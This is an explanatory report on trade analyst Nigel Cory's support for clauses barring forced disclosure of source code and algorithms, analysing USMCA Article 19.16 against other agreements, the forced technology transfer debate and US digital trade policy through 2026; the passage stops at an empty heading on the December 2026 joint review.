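# Nigel Cory on protecting source code and algorithms in trade agreements

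## What the source code clause in the USMCA says

Nigel Cory is a trade policy analyst who works on how governments regulate data, software and other digital trade. He spent eight years in Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, with postings in Malaysia and Afghanistan, and later researched Southeast Asia at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. According to *Nigel Cory*, a biography from the law firm Crowell & Moring, he was associate director for trade policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology think tank, from 2015 to 2024. Crowell & Moring (2024) announced in August 2024 that he had joined its consultancy, now called Crowell Global Advisors. USCC's *Nigel Cory Bio* (2026), from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists him as a director there in April 2026. Since 2023 he has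 also been a non-resident fellow at the National Bureau of Asian Research, a US research institute.

Cory supports clauses in trade agreements that stop a government from demanding a foreign company's source code (the human-readable instructions from which a program is built) or its algorithms as a condition of entering a market. He argues that such demands force companies to give up their technology, and that the clauses still allow governments to regulate.

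The source code clause is Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which has been in force since July 2020. In *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), ITIF, Cory's former employer, counts the clause among the most important binding commitments in the agreement's digital trade chapter. The United States declined in July 2026 to extend the USMCA in its current form, but the agreement remains in force. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), from the trade compliance association ICPA, lists no legally effective change to the digital chapter as of October 18, 2026.

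### Whose code, and which demands

The official text, in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), has two paragraphs. Under the first, none of the three governments may make disclosure of source code a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software, or products containing it such as cars or medical scanners, in its territory. The ban covers both "transfer", which means handing over the code, and "access", which would include letting officials read it on the company's premises. Companies keep most commercial source code secret, as Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission Fact-Finding Investigation* explains. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) treats China's demands for source code as part of a wider pattern of forced technology transfer.

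The article protects only code owned by "a person of another Party", which can be a company or an individual. Canada therefore may not demand a US or Mexican company's code as a condition of sale. The article does not prevent Canada from demanding a Canadian company's code, or any of the three governments from demanding a German or Chinese company's code.

Ownership also raises a problem for companies with local subsidiaries. The chapter's articles on data transfers and server location protect a "covered person", a term that includes a foreign company's investment inside the country. Article 19.16 does not use that term. If a US company has assigned its code to a subsidiary incorporated in Canada, the owner is arguably Canadian, so Canada could argue that the article does not apply.

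Only governments owe this duty, so no one breaches the treaty when a private bank refuses to buy a program until its own engineers have read the code. The demand must also be tied to market access. The first paragraph does not seem to cover a government that pays a subsidy only to companies willing to open their code, because those companies could go on selling without the subsidy.

The ban also covers any algorithm "expressed in that source code". The chapter defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". This very wide definition includes both a textbook sorting routine and the formula a lender's program uses to weigh income against debt. A government probably cannot avoid the ban by demanding the formula in plain English instead of the code. It is unclear how much explanation a government can ask for before the explanation amounts to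 the algorithm. The chapter does not define source code or mention model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves.

### What regulators and courts may still demand

The second paragraph, the regulator exception, allows a regulatory body or court to order a foreign company to preserve its source code or algorithm and make it available to the regulator. The order must be for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding".

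The power to order companies to preserve source code is useful because they rewrite their software all the time. A regulator looking into a decision from last March needs the version that was running then.

Nothing in the list requires the regulator to suspect wrongdoing. "Inspection" and "examination" are ordinary words for routine supervision, such as a visit from a bank examiner. The limit comes from the word "specific", but it is unclear whether that word qualifies only "investigation", the noun beside it, or all five nouns. If it qualifies all five, a regulator needs a particular case, product or company in view, and the exception would not cover a standing rule that every seller must file its code. Global Affairs Canada's account of the chapter, in *Canada Gazette, Part I, Volume 154, Number 34* (2020), repeats the list almost word for word and gives no definition.

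The paragraph names the regulatory body as the recipient and does not mention independent auditors, academic researchers or the public. Canadian critics argue in The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 Reversing Big Tech's Power Grab* that the USMCA article could impede AI regulation, and much of that dispute is about how broadly this exception applies.

Any disclosure under the exception is "subject to safeguards against unauthorized disclosure". The treaty does not list these safeguards, so each country can choose its own, such as sealed court filings or a secure room where officials read the code without copying it. A footnote adds that disclosure to the regulator does not weaken the code's status as a trade secret if the owner claims that status. Without the footnote, a competitor might argue that code shown to a regulator is no longer protected, because trade secret law protects information only while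 its owner keeps it secret. The footnote does not provide compensation if the code leaks.

### What lies outside the article

The digital trade chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a ministry buying software for its own use can insist on seeing the code. Global Affairs Canada confirms this reading for Article 19.16. ITIF regards this exemption as one of the chapter's flaws.

A second exemption covers information that a government holds or processes, or that someone else holds or processes for it, together with measures on how the government collects that information. It clearly covers tax records on a contractor's servers. On the broadest reading, it could cover every demand for code, since any code an agency receives becomes information the agency holds. That reading would leave Article 19.16 with almost no effect, and a dispute panel would be unlikely to accept it.

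Further exceptions sit in Chapter 32, which the International Trade Administration's *Exceptions and General Provisions* (2023) reproduces. For digital trade the chapter borrows three grounds from the World Trade Organization's services agreement, known as GATS. A government may depart from its commitments where a measure is:

- necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order;
- necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health;
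- necessary to secure compliance with other laws that are themselves consistent with the agreement, including laws on fraud, privacy and safety.

The last ground looks the most useful to a regulator who wants code, but it applies only where the demand is "necessary." A general demand for code is hard to defend if black-box testing, which uses only a program's inputs and outputs, would show just as well whether the program breaks the law.

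The security exception is looser because it leaves most of the judgment to the government, which may apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Chapter 32 also has exceptions for obligations to Indigenous peoples, for most tax measures and for Canada's cultural industries, such as film, music and broadcasting. If Canada relies on the cultural exception, the United States or Mexico may respond with a measure of equivalent commercial effect.

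Unlike the article on data transfers, Article 19.16 has no public policy exception of its own. The data transfer article lets a government restrict transfers where necessary for "a legitimate public policy objective", provided that the measure is not disguised protectionism and goes no further than it needs to. A government that wants source code has to fit its demand within the regulator exception or find a ground in Chapter 32.

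### How the wording compares with other agreements

The USMCA text grew out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a twelve-country agreement that the United States signed in 2016 and left in 2017. The partnership's source code clause is Article 14.17, which is available in English and Chinese in the Belt and Road Portal's *Electronic Commerce*. The EU and the UK took a different approach in Article 207 of their 2020 trade agreement, which the Council of the EU publishes.

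| | Trans-Pacific, Art. 14.17 | USMCA, Art. 19.16 | EU-UK, Art. 207 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred demand | Code as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | The same | Any demand for code, with or without a link to market access |
| Algorithms | No mention | Included | No mention |
| Software | Mass-market only, and none used for critical infrastructure | All | All |
| Courts and regulators | Patent requirements and disputes only | Any regulator or court, for a specific investigation or other listed proceeding | Courts and tribunals, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the public safety of users online |
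| Certification | No mention | No mention | General, security and prudential exceptions apply |

Access Partnership's *USMCA* points out that the negotiators widened the ban in two ways. They added algorithms, and they extended the ban from mass-market software to all software. The second change is probably the larger. Unlike the Trans-Pacific clause, the USMCA clause covers a program written to order for one bank and the control software of a power grid, where a government may have its strongest reasons to inspect the code.

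The negotiators also added the regulator exception, which the Trans-Pacific clause lacks. Under that clause, an agency investigating mass-market software would have to argue that its demand was not a condition of sale, or rely on the agreement's other exceptions. The USMCA therefore protects the source code of more software from more kinds of demand, but gives investigators a clearer right to see that code.

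The USMCA leaves out three provisions that were in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. They allowed companies to negotiate access to code by contract, allowed governments to order changes to code so that it complied with the law, and preserved patent disclosure rules. Leaving them out seems to change little, because the USMCA ban applies to governments and not to private contracts. An order to fix a program does not require the company to show anyone the code, and a company can sell software without holding a patent on it.

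Article 207, the EU-UK clause, has a broader ban than the USMCA because it lacks the words "as a condition", and it permits a shorter list of demands. The USMCA classifies those demands by the kind of proceeding, while Article 207 classifies them mostly by who is asking and why. A financial regulator investigating a lender's software has an obvious way to demand the source code under the USMCA. Under the EU-UK agreement, it would need a court order or one of the treaty's other exceptions, such as the prudential carve-out for measures that protect the financial system.

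The EU-UK text confirms that the general, security and prudential exceptions are available for measures taken in a pre-sale certification procedure. The USMCA clause has no equivalent sentence, although a government could still invoke Chapter 32. The EU-UK digital title, excerpted in the law firm Travers Smith's *Digital Trade*, also opens with a general statement of each side's right to regulate for purposes such as safety, privacy and consumer protection.

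### A worked example: credit scoring

Suppose a US company sells a credit-scoring program to private banks in Canada. The program calculates a score from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, which the banks use to decide who gets a loan.

In the first version of the case, Canada passes a law that bars banks from using a scoring program until the seller has deposited its source code with a federal agency. Article 19.16 prohibits this demand because the code belongs to a person of another Party and the law makes disclosure a condition of using the program. The procurement exemption does not apply because the buyers are private. If Canada rewrote the law to demand only the scoring formula, the ban on demanding algorithms would very likely cover that too. Canada could still defend the law under Chapter 32, for instance as necessary to enforce its privacy rules, but it would have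 to explain why it needed every seller's code before anyone had complained. The seller could not bring a dispute against Canada itself and would have to persuade the US government to do so.

Now suppose Canada has no such law and the program is already on sale. A woman whose loan application failed complains that the program marks down applicants from her neighbourhood. The regulator opens an investigation, orders the company to preserve the version that scored her, and asks to read the part of the code that handles addresses. The article permits this demand because it concerns one investigation, the code goes to the regulator, and the regulator must guard it against leaks. Global Affairs Canada reported in 2020 that the chapter required no amendment to Canadian legislation, so the regulator would use its existing powers under domestic law.

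A harder case falls between these two. The regulator might decide to examine the code of every scoring program on the Canadian market once a year, even without a complaint. Each review is an "examination" of an identified product, but the yearly scheme as a whole looks like a general rule. Audits of AI systems often take this form, and the text supports an argument for either reading.

Article 19.16 does not protect a US company from the US government, because in the United States the company is not "a person of another Party". Congress could require every US seller of credit-scoring software to deposit its code without breaching the article. But a law covering all sellers in the US market would also apply to Canadian and Mexican ones, and their governments could object. Congress could exempt those sellers, which would leave US companies with a heavier duty than their foreign competitors,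 or it could redraft the requirement to fit the regulator exception or one of the grounds in Chapter 32. The United States withdrew its support for similar rules at the World Trade Organization in 2023 because of concern about such limits on domestic law.

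## Cory's argument that disclosure demands force technology transfer

In *Maintaining American Innovation and Technology Leadership*, his written testimony to a House trade subcommittee on January 13, 2026, Cory set out the economic reasoning behind his support for source code clauses. He lists "source code and algorithm disclosure demands" among digital trade barriers, alongside discriminatory licensing and data localization (legal requirements to store or process data inside a country). His reasoning covers all these barriers together. Applying it to source code requires adding the step in which the code reaches a rival, which other writers describe more fully.

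### From a demand for code to less research

Cory's argument begins with governments that make disclosure a condition of market entry. His most direct example is a Vietnamese network-security law, which he criticised in ITIF's *The Worst Innovation Mercantilist Policies of 2016* (2017) for forcing companies to give the government their encryption keys and source code "as a condition of market access".

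A company facing such a law must hand over its secrets or give up the market. Qin (2019), a law professor, points out in *Forced Technology Transfer and the US–China Trade War* that the choice is worse for a company that has already built offices and hired staff there, because it may also lose that investment if it refuses. Qin uses "forced technology transfer" for any case in which a government requires a foreign company to share proprietary information to do business, including cases where officials obtain code during a licensing procedure or a security review.

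Officials could then pass the code to a domestic competitor, which could copy the parts that took longest to develop without paying for the research. The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), a US business group, goes further than Cory. It told Congress that countries without competitive technology industries often use disclosure requirements to obtain valuable US information (NFTC 2026).

Cory argues that software costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so companies need to sell the same product in many countries. He compares trade barriers to "a tax on scale and an uncertainty shock to investment". Suppose a program costs $100 million to write and earns $12 million in each of ten countries, for a profit of $20 million. If the company has to stay out of two of them, it earns $96 million and loses $4 million, so a company that foresaw this would not write the program.

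The same invented numbers show why a company might refuse to disclose. Entering the tenth country is worth $12 million, but a leak there that let a rival halve the company's earnings in all ten countries would cost it $60 million. The company should therefore stay out if it thinks the chance of a leak is above one in five. If the chance is close to zero, it can disclose the code and lose little beyond the cost of complying, so the argument depends heavily on how likely leaks are.

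Cory argues that lower expected returns leave less private money for research. He says US technology companies funded 76 percent of all US research and development in 2022, although that figure appears to be the share funded by all US businesses. He also treats every dollar of digital exports as money that companies can reinvest. Companies can also pay that money to shareholders, so the effect on research depends on what a company would have done with the lost revenue.

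### Contagion and the gap in WTO rules

Cory calls digital protectionism "contagious". He argues that when a large economy adopts a restrictive rule, others copy it and often make it stricter. ITIF (2017), announcing his report on Vietnam and other countries, had already linked the spread of such policies to the failure to update global trade rules. His main examples in 2026 are Europe's platform regulation, digital services taxes and cloud certification schemes, and the EU's AI Act. He also describes China as a model for authoritarian governments. These examples support the claim that digital regulation spreads, but they are weak evidence that demands for source code spread in the same way.

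In *Why China Should Be Disqualified From Participating in WTO Negotiations*, which ITIF published in May 2019, Cory explained why he thinks World Trade Organization (WTO) rules cannot stop the copying. The paper is about data flows and does not discuss source code, but his complaint about enforcement applies to both. WTO members agreed on most of the relevant rules in the mid-1990s. In 2016, China proposed that members clarify those rules instead of making new market access commitments. China's trade agreements with Australia and South Korea have e-commerce chapters, but neither country can bring a formal dispute under those chapters.

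The old rules still have some use. Cory describes a 2009 case in which a WTO panel found that China's commitments on distributing sound recordings also covered distribution over the internet. In 2012 another panel read China's commitment on payment services broadly enough to include the systems that process card transactions. But both cases depended on commitments China had made about particular services, and a company asked for its source code may have no such commitment to rely on. Cory therefore wants new rules that governments can enforce.

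Cory also wanted other countries to exclude China from the WTO talks until it agreed to binding commitments, especially on data flows. This is a problem for his case, because an agreement binds only its members and China is the country he criticises most. New rules could still discourage other countries from copying China. Vietnam, for example, accepted a source code clause for mass-market software when it and ten other countries concluded the CPTPP, the successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

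China has applied to join the CPTPP, and the prospect of membership may also put some pressure on it. According to *Navigating Source Code Disclosure Rules in International Trade Agreements*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, China's difficulty in settling its own disclosure rules is hindering its accession. The article suggests that China limit disclosure in general and define the exceptions.

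### China's security reviews

China's best-known measure of this kind is the security review under its Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017. Article 35 requires operators of critical information infrastructure to undergo a review before buying network products or services that might affect national security. The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, reported that foreign suppliers had to let the authorities inspect their products and verify them as "secure and controllable". It described the inspections as a demand for direct access to source code.

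*Taking a Bigger Byte*, Cory's testimony of April 30, 2026 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how China has since expanded the system. The current review rules, finalised in December 2021, are the third version in five years. They also cover companies that hold data on more than a million users and want to list their shares abroad, and the review office can open a case on its own initiative. In March 2023 it opened one against Micron, a US chipmaker, on security grounds, but the authorities never disclosed the factual basis. Amendments to the law that took effect on January 1, 2026 raised the maximum fine for severe violations to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, and allow the authorities to revoke a company's licence.

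Over the same period, China adopted a Foreign Investment Law that forbids officials to use administrative means to force technology transfer, as foreign companies feared they would. The law has been in force since January 2020. Qin notes that it also forbids officials to disclose trade secrets they learn at work. Qin reads the law as a gesture of compromise in the trade war, since China has never admitted that forced technology transfer takes place.

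A source code clause might not have stopped the reviews even if China had accepted one. The CPTPP clause exempts software used for critical infrastructure, where the reviews began. Under a clause like the USMCA's, China could have relied on the security exception, since it justifies the reviews on security grounds. Cory himself asks for narrow security exceptions in future WTO rules.

### What the figures measure

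In his January testimony, Cory says that $730 billion of the $1.153 trillion in services the United States exported in 2024 was digitally delivered. The Commerce Department table he cites counts digitally *deliverable* services, meaning those a company could supply over a network, whether or not it did. Either way, the figure measures the trade that barriers might affect, not the amount that any barrier has cost.

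Cory's figures on the spread of barriers cover restrictions on data, which can increase without any new demands for source code. He counts 35 countries with barriers to data transfers in 2017 and 62 in 2021, and says data localization measures rose from 67 to 144 over the same years. He also cites a 2025 count by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, of 248 digital trade barriers in the Asia-Pacific, 74 of them still in development. That total combines many kinds of barrier, so it does not show how common code demands are either.

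Measuring the harm from code demands would require knowing how often governments make them, how many companies refuse, and how often the code reaches a competitor. In 2018, USTR alleged that Chinese agencies had obtained source code they had no regulatory need for, which Qin describes as hard to prove. In confidential surveys by two US business groups, a significant number of companies reported pressure to transfer technology, which includes much more than code. China replied that USTR had no "solid evidence" of forced transfers.

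According to Yu (2022), in *The U.S.-China Forced Technology Transfer Dispute*, scholars also still disagree about how much technology has been transferred against companies' will and how much this has hurt the companies. Some of the commentators Yu cites reject the word "forced" because a company can weigh the benefits of a joint venture against its costs and decline.

Some of the more specific complaints about software also involve joint ventures. In testimony to the same US-China commission, the economist Lee Branstetter reported that European car makers complained of pressure to give software code to Chinese joint venture partners who might later compete with them. In these cases the potential rival gets the code without going through a regulator. A clause like Article 19.16 would apply only if the government itself required the disclosure, and Qin notes that outsiders can rarely tell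 whether a partner's request comes from the partner or from the state.

Qin's comparison of two industries suggests that the outcome depends on bargaining power. In high-speed rail, Siemens, Alstom, Bombardier and Kawasaki competed for contracts from a single state buyer, which required them to share technology with Chinese partners. Within about a decade, Chinese companies had improved on that technology and become the largest in the world market. Foreign car makers also had to form joint ventures, but as of 2019 they had apparently kept their key technologies while earning large profits. Pressure to transfer technology can therefore create a strong competitor, but the rail companies transferred theirs deliberately under contract, so their case is weak evidence about the risk of a leak from a government office.

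### Whether trade secret law is enough

Critics of the clause can reply that the law already prohibits agencies from passing the code to rivals, and that rivals gain nothing if an agency reads the code and keeps it secret. Qin gives the legal basis for this reply. Under Article 39 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, China must protect undisclosed information that companies submit to its agencies against unfair commercial use. When it joined the WTO in 2001, China also promised not to require technology transfer as a condition of approving foreign investment. Qin concludes that the basic law on compelled disclosure is clear and that the main problem is a lack of enforcement, whereas Cory holds that the rules themselves are inadequate.

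TRIPS may offer less protection than Qin suggests. The paragraph of Article 39 on information submitted to governments covers test data for medicines and farm chemicals, so a government could dispute whether it protects source code from misuse by officials. China's promise on investment approvals is more explicit, but it binds only China, so it would not help a company facing the same demand in Vietnam.

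Supporters of stronger rules answer that trade secret law works too late and requires evidence that companies rarely have. Qin reports that USTR found that Chinese officials often gave oral instructions, which left no paper trail, and that few companies would testify because they feared retaliation. Winning a case doesn't undo the disclosure, since the competitor has already read the code. A source code clause prohibits the demand for code, so nobody has to trace a leak. Cory's April testimony gives another reason to doubt domestic remedies in China, which is that no independent court can review the state's access to data. He is writing about data, but a company trying to sue a Chinese agency over leaked code would face the same courts.

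This answer is convincing for a written law like Vietnam's, where the text proves the demand, but less so for oral pressure, because a government complaining under a source code clause would still have to show that officials asked for the code. Qin thinks WTO litigation could overcome that problem. Panels have accepted industry surveys, press reports and officials' statements as evidence of unwritten measures. The United States filed a WTO complaint in March 2018, alleging breaches of TRIPS, but Qin regrets that it never litigated China's explicit promises on technology transfer. Without such a case, it is hard to know whether the existing rules are too weak or governments have not tried hard enough to use them.

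### Distillation takes capabilities without code

An AI company's rivals may not need its code. In his April testimony, Cory describes distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher" model. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. According to Cory, Chinese labs did it to US models without permission, opening fraudulent accounts, using proxy services to get around geographic restrictions, and sending carefully designed prompts on an industrial scale. He says they then trained competing models on the answers.

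The labs obtained all this through the API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Cory cites a legal analysis in the *China Business Law Journal* that found a trade secret claim is "legally complex" when a company has collected outputs this way rather than stolen source code or a model's internal parameters. A claim for breach of the provider's terms of service is more likely to succeed. Cory treats distillation mainly as a problem for US export controls on AI chips, because a lab that learns from another company's model needs less computing power to approach the same performance.

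Cory does not connect distillation to source code clauses, but his account implies that a clause like Article 19.16 would not prevent it. In distillation, a private lab collects a model's answers without any government having to demand anything, so a country could comply with the clause while its companies copied the capabilities of foreign models.

The clause could still protect an AI developer's training code, which may contain methods that a rival cannot work out from a model's answers. But it protects a smaller share of an AI company's value than of a conventional software company's, because conventional software consists largely of code.

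## Cory's argument that trade rules leave room for domestic law

On October 25, 2023, the United States stopped supporting its own proposals on data flows, data localization and source code at the WTO. *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that US officials announced the change in Geneva, where about 90 members were negotiating an e-commerce agreement. According to CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, USTR told congressional leaders that it wanted to "provide enough policy space" for debate at home. Policy space is a government's freedom to pass domestic laws without breaking its trade commitments.

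Cory replied that the United States already had this freedom, because digital trade rules interfere only with laws that discriminate and restrict trade more than necessary. That is roughly true of the USMCA's article on data transfers, but much less so of its source code clause.

### Tai's case for waiting

Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, explained the decision on December 7, 2023, in an interview transcribed as Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Katherine Tai* (2023). She said the United States had made its proposals in 2019 and that the domestic debate about technology had shifted greatly since then. The release of GPT-4 that spring had been a wake-up moment for her. She said only a few companies, almost all of them American, have the huge amounts of data and computing power needed to build such systems. In her view, trade rules on source code help determine how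 authority is divided between those companies and regulators, including when a company must disclose its code. She thought it would be "massive malpractice" to settle that in trade talks before the country had decided.

Her concern makes sense because a trade commitment also constrains later legislatures. If a future Congress wanted regulators to read the code of some products before sale, it would have to exempt foreign sellers, rely on an exception or break the commitment.

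The United States regained only part of this freedom when it dropped the WTO proposals. It still owed the same duty to Canada and Mexico under Article 19.16, and a similar one to Japan under a 2019 digital trade agreement. But a WTO agreement would have extended the duty to companies from many more countries, including China.

Tai was still defending the pause in June 2024. *Katherine Tai on Digital Trade Rules*, a blog post on her remarks, agrees with her that USTR may not be the right agency to lead on technology policy. It argues that the United States should have a position anyway, as most governments do, because negotiators have plenty of room to adjust the wording of commitments and exceptions.

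### Cory's reply

Cory first answered in November 2023 in *China Gains as U.S. Abandons Digital Policy Negotiations*, a Lawfare article he wrote with Samm Sacks, a specialist in China's technology policy. The article is mostly about data. Cory and Sacks argue that the US retreat helped China, which wants broad exceptions that let each government judge its own security needs. They say China has already used the idea of policy space to make some of its WTO commitments on services almost meaningless. They also expect small companies to suffer most from new restrictions, since large ones can afford to build data centres in each country.

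Cory and Sacks argue that trade rules on data flows and non-discrimination do not stop "fair and legitimate" regulation. They write that the USMCA did not stop California's Consumer Privacy Act and would not stop a federal privacy law or a new competition law "as long as these laws treat all firms the same". They add that Australia, New Zealand and Singapore have signed many digital trade agreements and have still updated their laws on privacy, cybersecurity and online content.

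In ITIF's *USTR Tai's Justification to Take a Time-out on Digital Trade* (December 13, 2023), Cory disputed Tai's point about timing. He argued that the United States does not need an AI law before it promises not to discriminate against foreign companies, or a privacy law before it promises not to require local data storage. For example, the Biden administration had negotiated a data privacy framework with the EU without a comprehensive federal privacy law.

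This argument works for promises that rule out only things the country does not want to do. If Congress is unlikely to require local data storage in any privacy law, it gives up little by promising not to. The argument is harder to make for source code, because access to code was one of the questions Tai said the country had not settled. Cory's examples in the post do not address access to code.

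Cory also argued that Congress had made its views clear by approving the USMCA. The agreement passed 385 to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate, as CSIS notes, but members were voting on all of it, including its rules on cars, farm goods and labour, so the vote is weak evidence of what they thought of Article 19.16. Cory also accused Tai of wanting foreign governments to target US technology companies because Congress had rejected competition bills that progressive Democrats supported. Tai's own explanation was that the United States had not yet made up its mind.

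### Equal treatment does not satisfy Article 19.16

In the December post, Cory wrote that digital trade rules "only become a problem" when domestic laws are discriminatory and act as an unnecessary and disproportionate barrier to trade. Article 19.4 of the USMCA, as published by the International Trade Administration, is a rule of this kind. It forbids each government to treat digital products from the other two countries less favourably than similar products, so a law that treats every company alike will usually comply.

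Article 19.16 makes no such comparison. A covered demand for code breaches it whatever the government requires of its own companies.

Cory and Sacks mention a new competition law. If Canada passed one that required every search engine, Canadian or foreign, to file its ranking algorithm with the competition authority before operating, the law would probably satisfy Article 19.4 because it would treat all firms the same. It would still breach Article 19.16 when Canada applied it to a US company, unless Canada could justify it under Chapter 32, as with the earlier credit-scoring law.

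Two arguments support writing the clause this way. A company whose code leaks to a rival is harmed just as much if the government also collected local companies' code. And if a country has no local companies in the market, a neutrally worded rule may affect only foreign ones. But supporters who make these arguments have to accept that the clause sometimes prevents even-handed regulation, which was Tai's concern.

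Cory's account fits the article on data transfers better than the one on source code. The data transfer article has a public policy exception that would cover a proportionate privacy law, but a law that requires disclosure of source code has to fit one of the narrower exceptions, even if it is proportionate.

### Did the privacy laws require access to code?

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets people find out what personal data a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop the company from selling it. The act does not make access to source code a condition of doing business. The state agency that now enforces it can audit companies and might ask for code in a particular case, but the regulator exception would probably cover such a request.

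The timing also weakens the example. California passed the act in 2018 and it took effect in January 2020, six months before the USMCA, so the agreement could hardly have stopped California from passing it. Voters did strengthen the act in November 2020, after the USMCA took effect. Any conflict would also have affected only a small part of the market, because in the United States Article 19.16 protects only software owned by Canadian or Mexican persons.

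The proposed federal law, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, is a more interesting test of Cory's argument than his discussion of it suggests. A House committee approved the bill in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. It would have required large data holders to assess algorithms that posed a serious risk of harm and to send the assessments to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Each assessment would have had to describe the algorithm's design process and methods in detail, but the bill did not require companies to hand over source code.

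Canada or Mexico could have argued that a detailed enough description amounts to the algorithm itself, which Article 19.16 also protects. The United States could have made two arguments in reply: that a description of methods is not an algorithm "expressed in" source code, and that the bill did not make filing a condition of sale. The second argument seems fairly strong, because a company that failed to file would have faced enforcement action rather than automatic exclusion from the market. Cory was probably right that the USMCA would not have blocked the bill. But his reason, that the bill did not discriminate or require local data storage, does not address whether the required description would count as a protected algorithm.

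In their one example that does concern source code, Cory and Sacks write that the source code clause in the EU-UK trade agreement did not stop the EU from enacting related provisions in its AI Act. The EU adopted the act only in 2024, after they wrote this. The act lets regulators see the source code of a high-risk AI system if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient.

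This is better evidence than the privacy laws, because it shows a source code clause alongside a law that provides for access to code. But it only supports a conclusion about the EU-UK clause, which is more explicit about pre-sale certification than the USMCA's. A dispute panel could also still find the law incompatible with the agreement, even though the EU passed it.

### Cory's view of exceptions

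If the clause can apply to reasonable laws, a government's freedom to regulate depends on the exceptions. Cory's main worry about exceptions is that governments abuse them. He explained this in ITIF's *USMCA Data and Digital Trade Provisions*, his 2021 review of the agreement's first year. The review is about data localization and does not discuss source code.

His main example was Mexico, where the central bank and banking regulator drafted rules in late 2020 that would have forced electronic payment companies to use cloud providers based in the country. Officials justified the rules on national security grounds that Cory considered vague and far-fetched. He thought the draft breached the USMCA's financial services chapter, which has its own ban on requiring local servers. Canada, by contrast, had removed two similar requirements from its banking law to comply with the agreement.

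The Trump administration reportedly did not object to Mexico's reasoning, partly because it had used national security to justify its own tariffs on steel and cars. Cory also criticised the US and Canadian governments for requiring local storage of some of their own data, which the agreement permits. He concluded that how countries use the exceptions may matter even more than the rules against localization.

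The same security exception applies to Article 19.16. If Mexico required payment companies to file their source code for security reasons, the United States would find it hard to prove that Mexico did not consider the measure necessary. Cory's warning therefore also applies to source code, at least for security measures. It is weaker for the exceptions on public order, health and compliance with other laws, because a dispute panel can decide for itself whether a measure is necessary under those exceptions.

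Narrower exceptions would reduce abuse but also leave less room for domestic law. In his January 2026 testimony, Cory came closest to saying how narrow he would make the exceptions. He recommended that Congress treat recurring "country-specific compliance gates" as presumptively trade-restrictive "unless clearly necessary and proportionate". He counts forced disclosure among these gates, along with data localization, unique certifications, and local content or investment mandates.

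This is advice about which foreign measures the United States should oppose, not a proposed treaty article. It would apply to any trading partner, even one that has never accepted a source code clause. Three kinds of demand show how its reasoning also differs from that of Article 19.16.

| Demand | Article 19.16 | Cory's test |
|---|---|---|
| Every seller must file its code before sale | Barred unless a Chapter 32 exception applies | Presumed restrictive, but acceptable if clearly necessary and proportionate |
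| A regulator wants one company's code after a complaint | Allowed, with safeguards against leaks and no need to prove necessity | Probably no presumption, because a single request is not a recurring gate |
| A regulator examines the code of every product once a year | Unclear | Probably presumed restrictive, with the same defence |

Cory's test gives governments more room than the USMCA does to defend general filing rules. Under his test, a government could cite any serious public purpose, while Chapter 32 of the USMCA requires a listed ground. Suppose a country required makers of insulin pumps to deposit their code in a sealed archive that officials could open only after a pump failed. Under Cory's test, the government could argue that the rule was proportionate because the archive was sealed and lives were at risk. Under the USMCA, the rule would breach Article 19.16 if the deposit counts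 as a transfer, and the government would then have to prove that the rule was necessary to protect health.

However, the word "clearly" raises the burden on the government, and Cory does not say who would decide whether a government had met it. If US trade officials applied the test, they would be judging rules that affect their own exporters. A treaty could give the decision to a neutral panel, as the USMCA does for data transfers. An exception of that kind in Article 19.16 would make Cory's 2023 claim about room for domestic law much more accurate.

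### The Digital Trade Promotion Act

The 2023 reversal also persuaded Cory that US policy was too easy to change. In his April 2026 testimony, he urged Congress to pass the Digital Trade Promotion Act, arguing that any administration can reverse US positions that have no basis in statute. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced the bill on December 9, 2025.

The U.S. Senate's *Digital Trade Promotion Act of 2025* would authorise the president to negotiate digital trade agreements and lists what they must contain. One required provision would stop governments from making foreign companies hand over or reveal their source code, algorithms, encryption technology, trade secrets or "other proprietary technology" in return for market access. The bill also states that the United States should work on global digital trade rules even while its domestic laws continue to develop, which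 supports Cory's side of the argument about timing.

The bill's list of protected technology is longer than the one in Article 19.16, and the addition of trade secrets could have large effects. Medicines regulators, for example, routinely require confidential details of how a company makes a drug before they approve it. The effects would therefore depend largely on the exceptions, which the bill describes only as allowing for "legitimate public policy objectives and national security". It does not require that a measure be necessary or proportionate, or mention regulators' investigations. Negotiators could use this wording to write a clause that leaves more room for domestic law than the USMCA's, or one with the kind of broad exception that Cory warns about.

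The bill would also do less to prevent another reversal than Cory suggests. Under its terms, the president "may" negotiate, so a future administration that shared Tai's doubts could decline to. The bill would, however, make agreements easier to conclude. The president would have to notify Congress 60 days before talks began and submit a report before signing. Unless Congress enacted a resolution against it, the agreement could then take effect after a 30-day review, which either chamber could extend.

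Source code does not seem to be the sponsors' main concern. A summary from Senator Todd Young's office, *Digital Trade Promotion Act*, lists data flows, digital taxes and consumer protection among the bill's priorities but leaves out source code. The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee. A page on the bill tracker PolicySoup, *Digital Trade Promotion Act of 2025*, still listed it there in June 2026, with no hearing or amendment on record, and it does not appear to have moved since. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

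### The joint review in December 2026

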